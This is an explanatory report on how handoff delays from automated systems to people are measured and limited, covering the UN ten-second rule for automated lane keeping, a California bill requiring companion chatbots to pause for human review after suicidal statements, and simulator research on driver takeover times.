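# Human takeover and handoff delay: how time limits are set and tested for AI systems that must stop and defer to people

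## What a handoff is and how its delay is measured

A handoff is the transfer of control from an automated system to a person. It runs from the event that makes the transfer necessary to the moment the person's action takes effect. Many systems are designed for a limited range of conditions and rely on a driver, an operator or a moderator to take over outside that range. Harm sometimes occurs before the handoff is complete. Regulators and legislators have set time limits for some handoffs, but others have none.

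On a motorway, an automated lane keeping system can steer, accelerate and brake a car for long stretches without the driver's help. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), under which countries in a UN agreement approve such cars, permits this at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver may be watching a film on the dashboard screen when the car's sensors detect that roadworks ahead have wiped out the lane markings. The film stops and the car issues a transition demand, which is a signal that the driver must take control within a set period. (Researchers also call this a "takeover request".) The driver looks up, makes sense of the road and steers. The takeover is the moment when the person has control and acts. If the driver doesn't take over, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill. Whatever a system does when nobody takes over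 is called its fallback.

The PAUSE Act, a California bill reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), sets out a handoff for when a user writes about wanting to die to a companion chatbot, a program for friendly conversation over weeks or months. The first time the operator's monitoring system detected such a statement, the user would see a warning and the contact details of 988, the American suicide and crisis line. If it detected a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the statements and decided what to do. The bill passed the state Assembly, but its author had three Senate committee hearings cancelled in June 2026, and it was not law at the start of July.

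The halt is the point at which a system stops the automated action it must stop, and it comes at a different stage in each of the two systems. The chatbot stops replying before any person knows there is a case. The car has to keep driving while its driver gets ready, so its halt comes last, when the driver takes the wheel or the fallback has brought the car to a stop.

### Stages and clocks

Handoff latency is the time from the triggering event to the takeover. Anyone who wants to shorten it needs to time each stage separately, because a slow sensor and an overworked moderator can produce the same total.

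| Stage | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | the triggering event happens | the system registers it |
| Halt | the system registers the event | the automated action stops |
| Alert | the system registers the event | a signal reaches a person or a staff queue |
| Person becoming free | the signal arrives | somebody drops other work and turns to it |
| Understanding | that person turns to the case | the person decides what to do |
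| Effective action | the person decides | the action changes the situation |

The latency is the total time taken by the five stages that follow one another. The halt runs alongside them, so its time is not added. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) divides the driver's share further into perceiving the warning, processing the situation, deciding, getting hands and feet ready, and carrying out the manoeuvre.

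A driver alone in a car can become free by looking up from a screen, but the wait for a remote operator depends on how many others are asking for help at the same time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) measured this wait in an experiment in which operators helped automated vehicles past road works. It defines "neglected time" as the period when a stopped vehicle has asked for help but the operator has not yet started on the request. The average neglected time per request rose with the number of requests. At every level of demand, vehicles waited least when operators used path planning and longest when they used trajectory guidance.

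Published "response times" often cover only some of these stages, and it is seldom clear from the label which ones. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published two figures for communication between its cars and its remote staff. Its *advice not control the role of remote assistance* gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. In a letter to Congress, summarised in Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company put the average time between a request for advice and its delivery at "a matter of seconds". The figures are consistent because the first covers only a signal crossing a network in one direction, while the second includes the time a person takes to look at the scene and answer. *LAVQA* (2025), a paper on remote help for self-driving vehicles, defines decision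 latency as human response time plus network transmission time, counted from the vehicle's query to the execution of the resulting action. The industry has no common limit even for the connection delay alone. After a 2026 inquiry into seven operators, Senator Markey's office reported that latency varied between them and that each was deciding for itself how much delay amounts to a safety risk.

Clocks also differ in when they start. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to what plant staff must do by hand during a fire, starts its timeline at the first indication of a fire. The fire may have been growing for some time by then, and the guide's diagrams place that growth before time zero. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* uses a wider window, from the reactor's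 shutdown to the undesired end state, and has a separate variable for the delay before the first cue. Under the California bill, the clock starts only when a statement is detected, so if the monitoring system misses one, the operator's records of pauses would show nothing wrong.

Researchers also disagree about when takeover time ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and found that they used basic terms inconsistently. An international standard defines takeover time as the time from the request to "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take that to mean when the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first conscious input, which they usually detect as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10 per cent down. Neither measure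 shows that the driver is driving well. Hua and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to regain stable control, so the reported delay depends on which endpoint is used.

Drivers with simpler assistance systems often take over without being asked, which leaves no request to time from. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which uses records of everyday driving, therefore measures the time from the driver's first action to the logged moment when the automation switched off. This is a sensible choice, but it would be a mistake to average the result with takeover times from simulators, because they are different quantities.

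### Time available, time required and time margin

A latency of eight seconds is neither good nor bad until one knows how long the situation allows. Time available is how long there is before harm can no longer be prevented. Time required is how long the system and the person need to complete the handoff. The difference is the time margin:

time margin = time available − time required

The time required and the time available must be counted from the same starting point. The margin between them is then the same whichever starting point is used, but the choice changes how slow detection shows up. If counting starts at the triggering event, slow detection lengthens the time required. If it starts at the first cue, as in the nuclear guide, slow detection shortens the time available, so the emergency seems harder for the staff even though the detector is the problem.

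The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission expresses the margin as a percentage. If a crew completes an action in 15 minutes during a demonstration, and 30 minutes would still have prevented damage, the margin is 100 per cent. The commission adds that this factor of two is an illustration, not a general rule. In research on driving, Liang and colleagues define the time a car should allow as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. From the studies they tabulate, they calculate a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended time is margin. A longer buffer is not always better, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

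For the car, the time available depends on distance and speed. Under the UN regulation, the car must wait at least ten seconds after a transition demand before it begins its own stop, except in a severe failure. In ten seconds it covers about 167 m at a constant 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) and about 361 m at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second). It then brakes, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. A vehicle at speed *v* that brakes at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which at 4 metres per second squared is about 35 m from the lower speed and 163 m from the higher. If no driver responds, the car therefore travels about 200 m from the transition demand to a stop at 60 km/h, and about 524 m at 130 km/h.

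If a car is travelling at 130 km/h and the lane markings disappear 400 m ahead when it issues the demand, it will reach that point in 11 seconds. A driver who needs 8 seconds to take over has 3 seconds to spare. But if the driver is asleep and the car stays at full speed for the ten-second wait before its fallback begins, it will need 163 m to brake to a stop and have only 39 m left. The car could avoid this by slowing down during the wait, which the regulation allows, or by detecting the problem sooner. For events known in advance, such as the motorway exit where the system must switch off, the regulation requires a demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching them.

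That calculation is not possible for the chatbot, because nobody can tell from a conversation how long a person has. The times for each stage can still be added up. All the times in the following table are assumptions, chosen to show how the total changes with them.

| What happens | Assumed time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| User first states an intention to die, in oblique words; the system flags only a later, plainer message and shows the warning | 40 min | 40 min |
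| User writes a further statement that the system flags; the chatbot pauses | 6 min | 46 min |
| The case reaches the moderators' queue | 10 s | 46 min 10 s |
| A moderator becomes free | 4 min | 50 min 10 s |
| The moderator reads the conversation and decides | 3 min | 53 min 10 s |
| The moderator's action reaches the user | 50 s | 54 min |

The company in this example could truthfully report that a moderator acts within eight minutes of a pause, even though the user has waited 54 minutes. If the company hired enough people to halve the time taken after the pause, the total would fall to 50 minutes. If it kept the same staff but its system recognised the first statement as the user wrote it, with the second still following six minutes later, the total would fall to 14 minutes. If the time available was 30 minutes, the original handoff missed the limit by 24 minutes, and would still have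 missed it by 16 if moderators had acted instantly. With the better detector, the handoff would meet the limit with a margin of 16 minutes.

The proportions would change under other assumptions. For example, a company with no moderators on duty at night would have its longest delay further down the table. Still, the staff stages are easy for companies to time because a computer logs when each one starts and ends. To time detection, somebody has to review the conversation and decide when the danger first showed.

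### Averages, percentiles and the case where nobody comes

Most people respond quickly to an alarm, but a few respond very slowly. Liang and colleagues warn that a time allowance based on the mean underestimates what slower drivers need. In one experiment from their review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If these times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long upper tail, half the drivers would take over within about 4.0 seconds, but one in twenty would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in a hundred more than 10.3 seconds. If the car allowed only the average time, roughly four in ten drivers would not have taken over before the time ran out.

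A limit on handoff latency should therefore apply to a high percentile, meaning the time within which 95 or 99 per cent of handoffs are complete. Call centres and crisis lines use the same kind of target, called a service level, for the share of requests to be answered within a given time. The choice of percentile depends on how bad the remaining cases are.

Averages also leave out handoffs that are never completed, which is a less obvious defect than the first and probably does more damage. If nine requests out of ten are answered in 20 seconds and the tenth is never answered, the average response time is 20 seconds, the same as if all ten had been answered in 20 seconds. The unanswered request does lower the service level, provided that the operator divides by all requests made.

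Percentile limits can be misleading when an organisation sets them separately for each stage. Suppose each of the five stages that make up the latency finishes within its limit 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All five will be on time in only about 77 per cent of handoffs (0.95 to the fifth power). Some of the other handoffs will still meet the overall limit, because a quick stage can make up for a slow one. The limit on the whole handoff is the one that matters for safety, so the organisation has to measure the total delay directly.

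The nuclear guide distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions. An action is *feasible* if people can do it within the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is *reliable* if different crews can do it repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. One successful demonstration establishes only feasibility, and rare slow cases may not appear until a great many trials have been run.

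Even when 99 per cent of drivers meet a time limit, one in a hundred can be expected to miss it, and on a busy road network that is a lot of cars. A time limit therefore also needs a fallback. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) has ministers require, as far as reasonably practicable, both a transition period long enough for the person to prepare and take control and a vehicle that deals safely with a person who fails to do so. The California bill has a fallback too, since the conversation stays paused and the crisis line's details stay on the screen. But it sets no maximum for the moderator's review, so a pause of two days would comply as long as the operator recorded its length.

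### When stopping is itself a hazard

Fallbacks are easy to design where stopping is safe. A program that sorts documents can wait overnight for a person to answer a question, and the work only starts late the next morning. A car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely do the same, because the traffic behind it does not expect a stationary vehicle. The United Nations regulation therefore forbids the car to come to a standstill during the transition unless the situation requires it, and requires the fallback to find the stopping place with the least risk. This is the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes, and otherwise its own lane. Stopping there may create a new danger, so the delay should be measured until someone has moved the vehicle.

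Whether a machine can stop safely depends on where and when it stops as much as on the machine itself. A driverless taxi that can stop harmlessly at an empty kerb is dangerous if it stops across the entrance to a fire station. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed American standards meant to keep such taxis out of the way of emergency crews.

It is harder to judge whether pausing a chatbot is safe. A paused chatbot can't write anything harmful, and the bill's findings cite crisis counselling research in which a pause lowers emotional intensity and impulsiveness. But the user may have been talking to nobody else, and a pause that leads to no human contact leaves that person alone at the worst time. In that case, a halt within a second of detection succeeds as measured by halt time but starts a new risk for the user, so the length of the pause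 becomes a safety limit too.

### Ways of checking a limit

In an analysis, analysts add up estimated times for the stages and compare the total with the calculated time available, often before the system is built. In a simulator test, researchers time real people responding to an artificial emergency. When the system is a chatbot, the artificial part is a simulated user, either scripted or played by an AI. In a drill, announced or not, real staff carry out the handoff while being timed. The nuclear guide calls for a randomly chosen crew and tools left in their usual places, so that the result doesn't depend on special preparation. Field records of handoffs in ordinary use show how people behave when no experimenter is watching, but they contain few of the rare emergencies for which the limit exists. In an incident inquiry, investigators reconstruct a handoff that went wrong. Because the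 harm has already happened, they can work backwards from it to a triggering event that the system's own log may never have recorded.

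## The ten-second limit for self-driving on motorways

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping probably sets the most detailed legal timetable for a handoff. After asking the driver to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins a controlled stop. The regulation sets no latest time for the stop to begin. The ten seconds are also not a deadline for the driver, who can still take the wheel after twelve seconds, while the car is braking.

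### From the demand to the standstill

Before approval, the manufacturer must declare the kinds of situation in which the car will issue a demand. These include motorway exits, roadworks, bad weather and loads that have fallen off lorries. The car must also issue a demand at once if a fault prevents the system from meeting the regulation, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Pressing the brake or accelerator, or switching on an indicator, also triggers a demand, presumably because a partial intervention leaves it unclear who is driving.

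The demand to take over starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. The car also displays a picture of hands on a steering wheel. It cannot stop a film playing on the driver's phone. The table below shows the sequence for a driver who never responds, in a car travelling at 130 km/h.

| Time since the demand began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The warning starts; the car keeps driving and may slow down |
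| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | The controlled stop begins, the hazard lights come on and the warning changes again |
| 13 s at the earliest, in most cases | The car may start to change lane towards a safer stopping place |
| about 19 s | The car is stationary, if it began to brake at 10 s and braked steadily at 4 m/s² |

In the regulation, the controlled stop is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car may very briefly brake harder than 4 metres per second squared to jolt the driver into paying attention. It normally has to wait three seconds before changing lane, to give the traffic behind time to notice, but it may move sooner if, for example, the hard shoulder is about to end. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off, the hazard lights stay on and the car won't move again without a person's input. The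 driver cannot use the system again until the engine next starts, which is a mild penalty for ignoring a demand to take over.

When a single sensor fails, the car normally demands that the driver take over but still allows the full ten seconds. After a severe failure, the car may begin its stop immediately and brake harder, and it need only "aim at" a safe transfer to the driver. The regulation's examples of severe failures include a failed electronic control unit, a loss of power, failed brakes and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The driver therefore loses the guaranteed ten seconds when the car is least able to keep driving. This is hard to avoid, since a car without power cannot drive on for ten seconds.

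If the car can avoid a crash only by braking at 5 metres per second squared or more, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, even during a transition demand. It brakes fully if necessary and sometimes swerves. A driver who grabs the wheel during the manoeuvre may not get control straight away, because the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed.

### Who is available, and who has taken over

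An unconscious driver cannot take over however much notice the car gives, so the car must check continually that the driver can respond. It must have detected at least two separate signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. Otherwise it must treat the driver as unavailable and immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car issues a transition demand.

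If a driver loses consciousness immediately after giving the second sign, these intervals can add up to 55 seconds. The car may take 30 seconds to detect the problem and 15 more to issue the demand, and it must then wait another ten before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it covers almost 2 km in that time. With braking, it comes to rest after about 64 seconds and 2.1 km. A camera that recognises closed eyes could shorten the first interval a good deal, and the regulation allows the system to classify a driver as unavailable at any time. But a manufacturer that used the full allowance would still comply.

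The test for having taken over is stricter than the test for being available. A driver can take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road or mirrors. Braking without holding the wheel slows the car but does not switch the system off.

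This is a better endpoint than hands on the wheel alone, though it still doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation. The regulation partly addresses this by forbidding the car to switch automatically to a lesser assistance system that keeps steering or controlling speed. Otherwise a driver might believe the car was still doing some of the work, or wrongly believe that it was not. The car may, however, phase out small steering corrections while the driver gets used to the wheel.

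### What the approval tests measure

A national approval authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, checks all this in three ways. The first is an audit, for which the manufacturer hands over a description of the system, a list of the situations that lead to a demand and an analysis of what could go wrong. The manufacturer must also show that the system will not raise the overall risk to the car's occupants and other road users above that of manual driving. The authority checks selected hazards and examines how the company manages safety. It also simulates a fault in at least one unit of the system to see how the car reacts, but the regulation does not allow it to test several faults at once.

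On a closed track, the car has to cope with stationary motorcycles, a crossing pedestrian dummy, vehicles that cut in and a leading car that brakes hard. The authority chooses the speeds and distances, and includes some collisions that no system could avoid, to check that the car doesn't abruptly change its behaviour or switch off. Testers may also create faults or push the car to the edge of its operating conditions. They check that planned and unplanned events trigger a takeover demand, that the warning escalates and that the controlled stop follows.

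The last test is a drive in ordinary traffic. The drive must cover every compulsory scenario and include at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if the system is designed for it, ten hours in free-flowing traffic. Otherwise it must last at least 16 hours. The compulsory scenarios include taking control with the wheel, the accelerator and the brake. Tunnels, roadworks, toll stations and the end of the motorway are only recommended, and if the drive includes none of them, the manufacturer may offer documents instead. This is odd for a regulation about handoffs, because drivers are most likely to receive a demand to take over in these places.

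All three methods test the machine. A person has to sit in the car and take the wheel so that the authority can see whether the system gives back control, but this person knows the demand is coming. No compulsory test puts a sample of ordinary drivers, absorbed in a film, through a transition demand, and there is no pass mark for the share who must take over within ten seconds. The closest thing is "testing with real end users", which appears in a list of methods that a manufacturer may use to support its case. Yet the regulation requires a demand to leave sufficient time for a safe return to manual driving. The authority can confirm that the car waited ten seconds, but it has to take it largely on trust that ten seconds is enough. IoTA's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all lane keeping systems* reports that some participants in a study for Britain's Department for Transport took longer.

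Cars in use could supply the missing evidence. Each one has a recorder that logs every takeover demand and its cause, every switch-off and the control the driver used, and every minimum risk manoeuvre. The interval between a demand and a switch-off shows how long the driver took to take over. The recorder logs times in whole seconds and each may be wrong by one second, so opposite errors could put the interval out by two seconds. That error is large compared with an average takeover time, but the records would still show when a driver took about 20 seconds.

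The recorder also cannot show how long the car took to detect a problem before it issued the demand. Manufacturers must report critical incidents such as collisions to the authorities, but the regulation does not require them to compile or publish takeover times.

### Four seconds, then ten

The first figure that UN delegates settled on was much shorter. In November 2015, a drafting group on "automatically commanded steering functions" was revising an older regulation on steering equipment, and Japan presented a simulator study of drivers returning to manual steering on a motorway. GlobalAutoRegs' *Results of NTSEL study on ACSF transition time* (2015), a page on a website that archives UN working papers, includes notes of the discussion. Some of the drivers were members of the delegations. The Dutch delegate objected that they had known something would happen, so their times were probably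 the minimum. The German delegate found the test very realistic because some of the drivers were drowsy, apparently from jet lag. Sweden asked why drivers had responded faster without a warning than with one, and Japan suggested that people relax when they expect to be warned.

The chair concluded that two seconds should be the minimum and that four were appropriate. Japan's own proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements* (2015), was for between two and four seconds, depending on circumstances such as a bend or an imminent collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Sweden and the Netherlands worried that the numbers were too low, and OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, replied that four seconds should be enough. The group agreed on four seconds in normal conditions and an immediate warning in emergencies.

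Delegates considered more than human reaction time. Notes of the same meeting on GlobalAutoRegs show that they saw little difficulty with a planned exit, since the car would be working perfectly, but were more concerned about a sudden event or a failure. The chair expected engineers to achieve four seconds by the time the rule took effect. That remark makes sense only if the doubt was about how long the car could keep driving after something had gone wrong. A transition time is both the time the driver has to take over and the time the manufacturer promises the car will keep driving. In 2015, the industry was ready to promise only about four seconds.

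The group also debated how often to check on the driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend Par.5.6.1.x in R79* (2016) would have allowed an interval as long as the car took to travel 1,500 m, up to 180 seconds. That is 90 seconds at 60 km/h and about 42 seconds at 130 km/h. The final regulation's 30-second interval is stricter at both speeds.

The group received more research before it wrote the lane keeping regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* lists the papers for the group's June 2018 session, which include a Korean comparison of takeover times by demographics, behaviour and strength of warning. Several drafts of the regulation were circulating by November 2019, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list for that month's session. The European Commission's draft required the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds unless the driver intervened. The number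 was in square brackets, which in such drafts usually mean that delegates have not yet settled a point. The final text dropped the brackets and moved the number to the sentence about when the controlled stop may begin.

The 2015 discussion can explain a four-second rule but not a ten-second one. The most likely reason for the increase is that the task had changed. The earlier proposals amended a regulation on steering, whereas the new one put the system in primary control of the car for long periods and let the driver do something else. Cars had probably also become better at continuing to operate after a fault. Neither reason explains why the limit is ten seconds rather than eight or twelve, and the number looks more like a negotiated round figure than the result of an experiment. Four seconds remains in the regulation as the latest point at which the warning must escalate, although that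 may be a coincidence.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

The regulation was approved in June 2020, according to the Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)*. The European Union and Japan were among those that applied it from 22 January 2021, the United Nations' starting date. It limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h, which on a motorway restricts its use to traffic jams. Mercedes was the first manufacturer to meet the requirements, and Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority granted the approval.

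Germany had already proposed 130 km/h in September 2020. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, most of the delegations that spoke were fairly supportive, but Switzerland called the increase counterproductive because it was revising its own traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. UN delegates adopted the higher limit in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), and it took effect in January 2023.

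The ten-second limit stayed the same, as did the four-second escalation and the driver-checking intervals set in the United Nations' original text. This is arguably reasonable, since a person needs about as long to look up from a film at 130 km/h as at 60. But at the higher speed, the car covers any given distance in less than half the time.

The amendment addressed this through the car's sensors and its fallback. A car limited to 60 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 46 m ahead, and one that travels at 130 km/h, at least 150 m ahead. Those distances assume braking at 5 metres per second squared, which takes about 28 m from the lower speed and 130 m from the higher. But a car at 130 km/h covers 150 m in 4.2 seconds, so if a blocked lane comes into view only at that distance, the car will reach it before the driver's ten seconds are over.

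The driver therefore can't be the main protection against a hazard the car detects late. Instead, the regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind an obstacle at any operating speed. If lane markings are missing, the car must follow a suitable path based on the surrounding traffic and the road layout. The ten-second allowance is safe only if the car can keep driving, or stop, in the conditions that triggered the takeover request.

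Any car approved for more than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at walking pace, but above that speed it need only have strategies that reduce the chance of a collision.

### The British Act and the newer rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a transition period in section 7 and imposes a general duty to allow enough time, but it does not set one length for all vehicles. A car that lets its driver recline and sleep could therefore have a longer period than one that requires the driver to sit upright, and ministers could revise the figure as simulator evidence accumulates.

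The British approach differs less from the UN's than it first appears, because the UN regulation also contains a general duty to allow sufficient time and adds a ten-second minimum. The minimum gives manufacturers a definite figure to design for and is easy for authorities to check, but a car can meet it without anyone having shown that the time is enough. Under the British wording, whoever authorises the vehicle must decide whether the time is enough, though an authority with little evidence may simply adopt the UN's ten seconds.

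UN Regulation No. 157 remains in use. Until 1 September 2027, countries that apply it must accept approvals granted before September 2023 under the original 60 km/h version. Delegates are still amending the newer version, and an agenda from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, lists a proposal for a fourth supplement to it. Germany also wants to restore a rule that the approving authority must inform other countries before it approves a car intended for their roads, and give them evidence that the car can follow their traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that in January 2026 Germany's representative wanted to see the final wording of a broader UN regulation before developing this proposal further.

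That broader regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, covers automated driving systems in general and has a companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both are the work of WP.29, the UN forum where governments including those of the United States, China, Japan and the EU countries coordinate vehicle rules, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The companion text matters because the United States and China are not parties to the agreement under which Regulation No. 157 operates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, drafters expect at least two more rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

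In April 2026, Japan's economy ministry, METI, announced two international standards for "motorway chauffeur systems", which are used in the same kind of car. One covers general requirements, and the other covers requirements and test procedures for discretionary lane changes by the system.

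## Driving-simulator experiments on how fast people take over

Most of the evidence on whether ten seconds is enough time to take over comes from driving simulators, because approval tests for automated lane keeping don't measure how quickly ordinary drivers respond. Thousands of volunteers have taken control of simulated cars, and in most experiments the average takeover time was under five seconds. It is less clear how far those averages apply to a driver on a real road who has been watching films for an hour and has never had to take over before.

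### The standard experiment

A volunteer sits in a car body, or at a desk, facing screens that show a motorway. The simulated car drives itself for a few minutes while the volunteer reads, watches a video or plays a game. The researchers then issue a takeover request at a chosen moment, such as seven seconds before the car would reach two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. They call this available time the lead time or time budget.

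Researchers then time up to four moments. Eye-tracking glasses record the first glance at the road, and a camera or sensor shows when the hands reach the wheel. The simulator logs the first deliberate steering or braking, which most papers report as the takeover time. Stable control comes last and is the hardest to time, because researchers have to decide how much weaving is normal.

Drivers' first reactions can be a misleading sign of how fast they take over. According to *Other activities during conditional automation*, a literature review by the British transport research company TRL, drivers glance at the road and move their hands at about the same time, both fairly quickly. They then seem to need time to recalibrate, and may drift across lane boundaries in the first few seconds.

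The 40-second figure for stable control that Hua and colleagues cite comes from *Transition to manual* (2014), a simulator study at the University of Leeds. They attribute the long times partly to drivers being unable to predict when the automation would switch off, so the figure is not a general estimate.

### What lengthens takeover time

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine handoffs such as planned motorway exits, which drivers will meet far more often than the emergencies early research concentrated on. They asked 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 to take over at their own pace while the simulated car travelled at 70 mph. Requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and drivers who had been busy with another task took longer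 to respond.

The researchers advised designers not to rely on averages and warned against using lead times from research on emergencies. Claims Journal (2017) reported that they thought a lead time of about seven seconds could make a routine handoff stressful enough for drivers to swerve or change lanes suddenly.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to find out what causes the differences.

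| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long lead time instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
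| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and so take over promptly even when there is no need.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model in which the effects multiply. For an urgent request with sound, made to a driver doing a visual task with free hands, the model predicts an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds. A handheld device raises this baseline to 2.71 seconds (1.26 times as long), and low urgency alone raises it to 3.43 seconds (1.60 times as long). A driver holding a phone when a low-urgency request arrives should therefore take about 4.3 seconds on average (2.15 × 1.26 × 1.60).

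Findings on how traffic affects takeover time conflict. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links each increase in traffic volume to takeover times about 11 per cent shorter. But Körber and colleagues (2016), whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, found that young drivers with no other task took longer in dense traffic (3.52 seconds) than in light traffic (2.58 seconds). Both effects may be real, since a crowded road makes the situation feel more urgent but also gives the driver more to check.

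### Short warnings produce quick responses

Drivers tended to take longer to take over when they had more warning, which complicates setting a time limit. In Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 earlier studies, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds with three seconds' warning, 2.05 with four, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven. In an experiment by Politis and colleagues (2018), people given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds.

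Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel, but they skip these steps when a crash is imminent. An average takeover time of two seconds after a five-second warning therefore shows that people hurry when they have to, but not that five seconds is enough.

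Short warnings also keep slow responses out of the data. If the car hits the obstacle five seconds after the warning, nobody can have a recorded takeover time of eight seconds. Drivers who never react are missing from the average too.

Researchers who compare several lead times usually find that people can take over within the short ones, but still recommend something longer. Gold and colleagues (2013) measured average takeover times of 2.10 seconds with a five-second warning and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second one, yet recommended at least seven seconds. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested warnings of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recommended 15, although all four averages were between 2.07 and 3.47 seconds. In the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended lead times range from 5 to 15 seconds. Some of this spread reflects the researchers' different aims, such as avoiding crashes,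 keeping traffic moving or making drivers comfortable.

A slow response under a long warning does not prove that a shorter warning would fail. Someone who takes twelve seconds when nothing is urgent might have managed in six. To show that a lead time is adequate, an experiment has to measure how well people drive after taking over.

### Scoring the quality of a takeover

Judging drivers by takeover time alone can favour a less safe response. Suppose a broken-down car is blocking the lane and two drivers get the same request to take over. One grabs the wheel after 1.5 seconds and brakes hard in front of a lorry. The other takes five seconds, checks the mirror and moves into an empty lane.

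Researchers score takeover quality mainly from the simulator's log. The simplest measure is whether the car crashed. A finer measure is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, so a car moving at 20 metres per second, 40 m from a stationary vehicle, has two seconds left. The minimum is the lowest value reached. Other common measures are the hardest braking, the sharpest sideways acceleration, the variation in steering angle and the distance from the middle of the lane. Eye trackers can also show whether the driver looked in the mirrors.

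Researchers have no agreed way to combine these. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, and warn that studies using different ones can reach opposite conclusions. Hard braking, for example, usually counts against a driver, but it is sometimes the right response. Some studies don't measure takeover quality objectively at all. *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assessed 107 papers in full and excluded 21 because they had no such measure.

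Experiments that measure both how fast and how well drivers take over often find that a distracting task harms quality more than speed. The literature review in the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes several. Zeeb and colleagues (2016) found that reading or watching videos had no significant effect on how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel, but these drivers then strayed further from the middle of the lane. In a study by Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018), distracted drivers took control fairly quickly but were up to five seconds slower than undistracted drivers to first look at a side mirror or the speedometer.

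Understanding the traffic takes longer still. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reconstruct the vehicles' positions. People needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reconstruct the positions, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other vehicles' relative speeds. A driver who takes over after three seconds probably doesn't fully understand the surrounding traffic. That may not matter on a clear road, where staying in lane is enough, but it matters a great deal if the driver has to change lanes.

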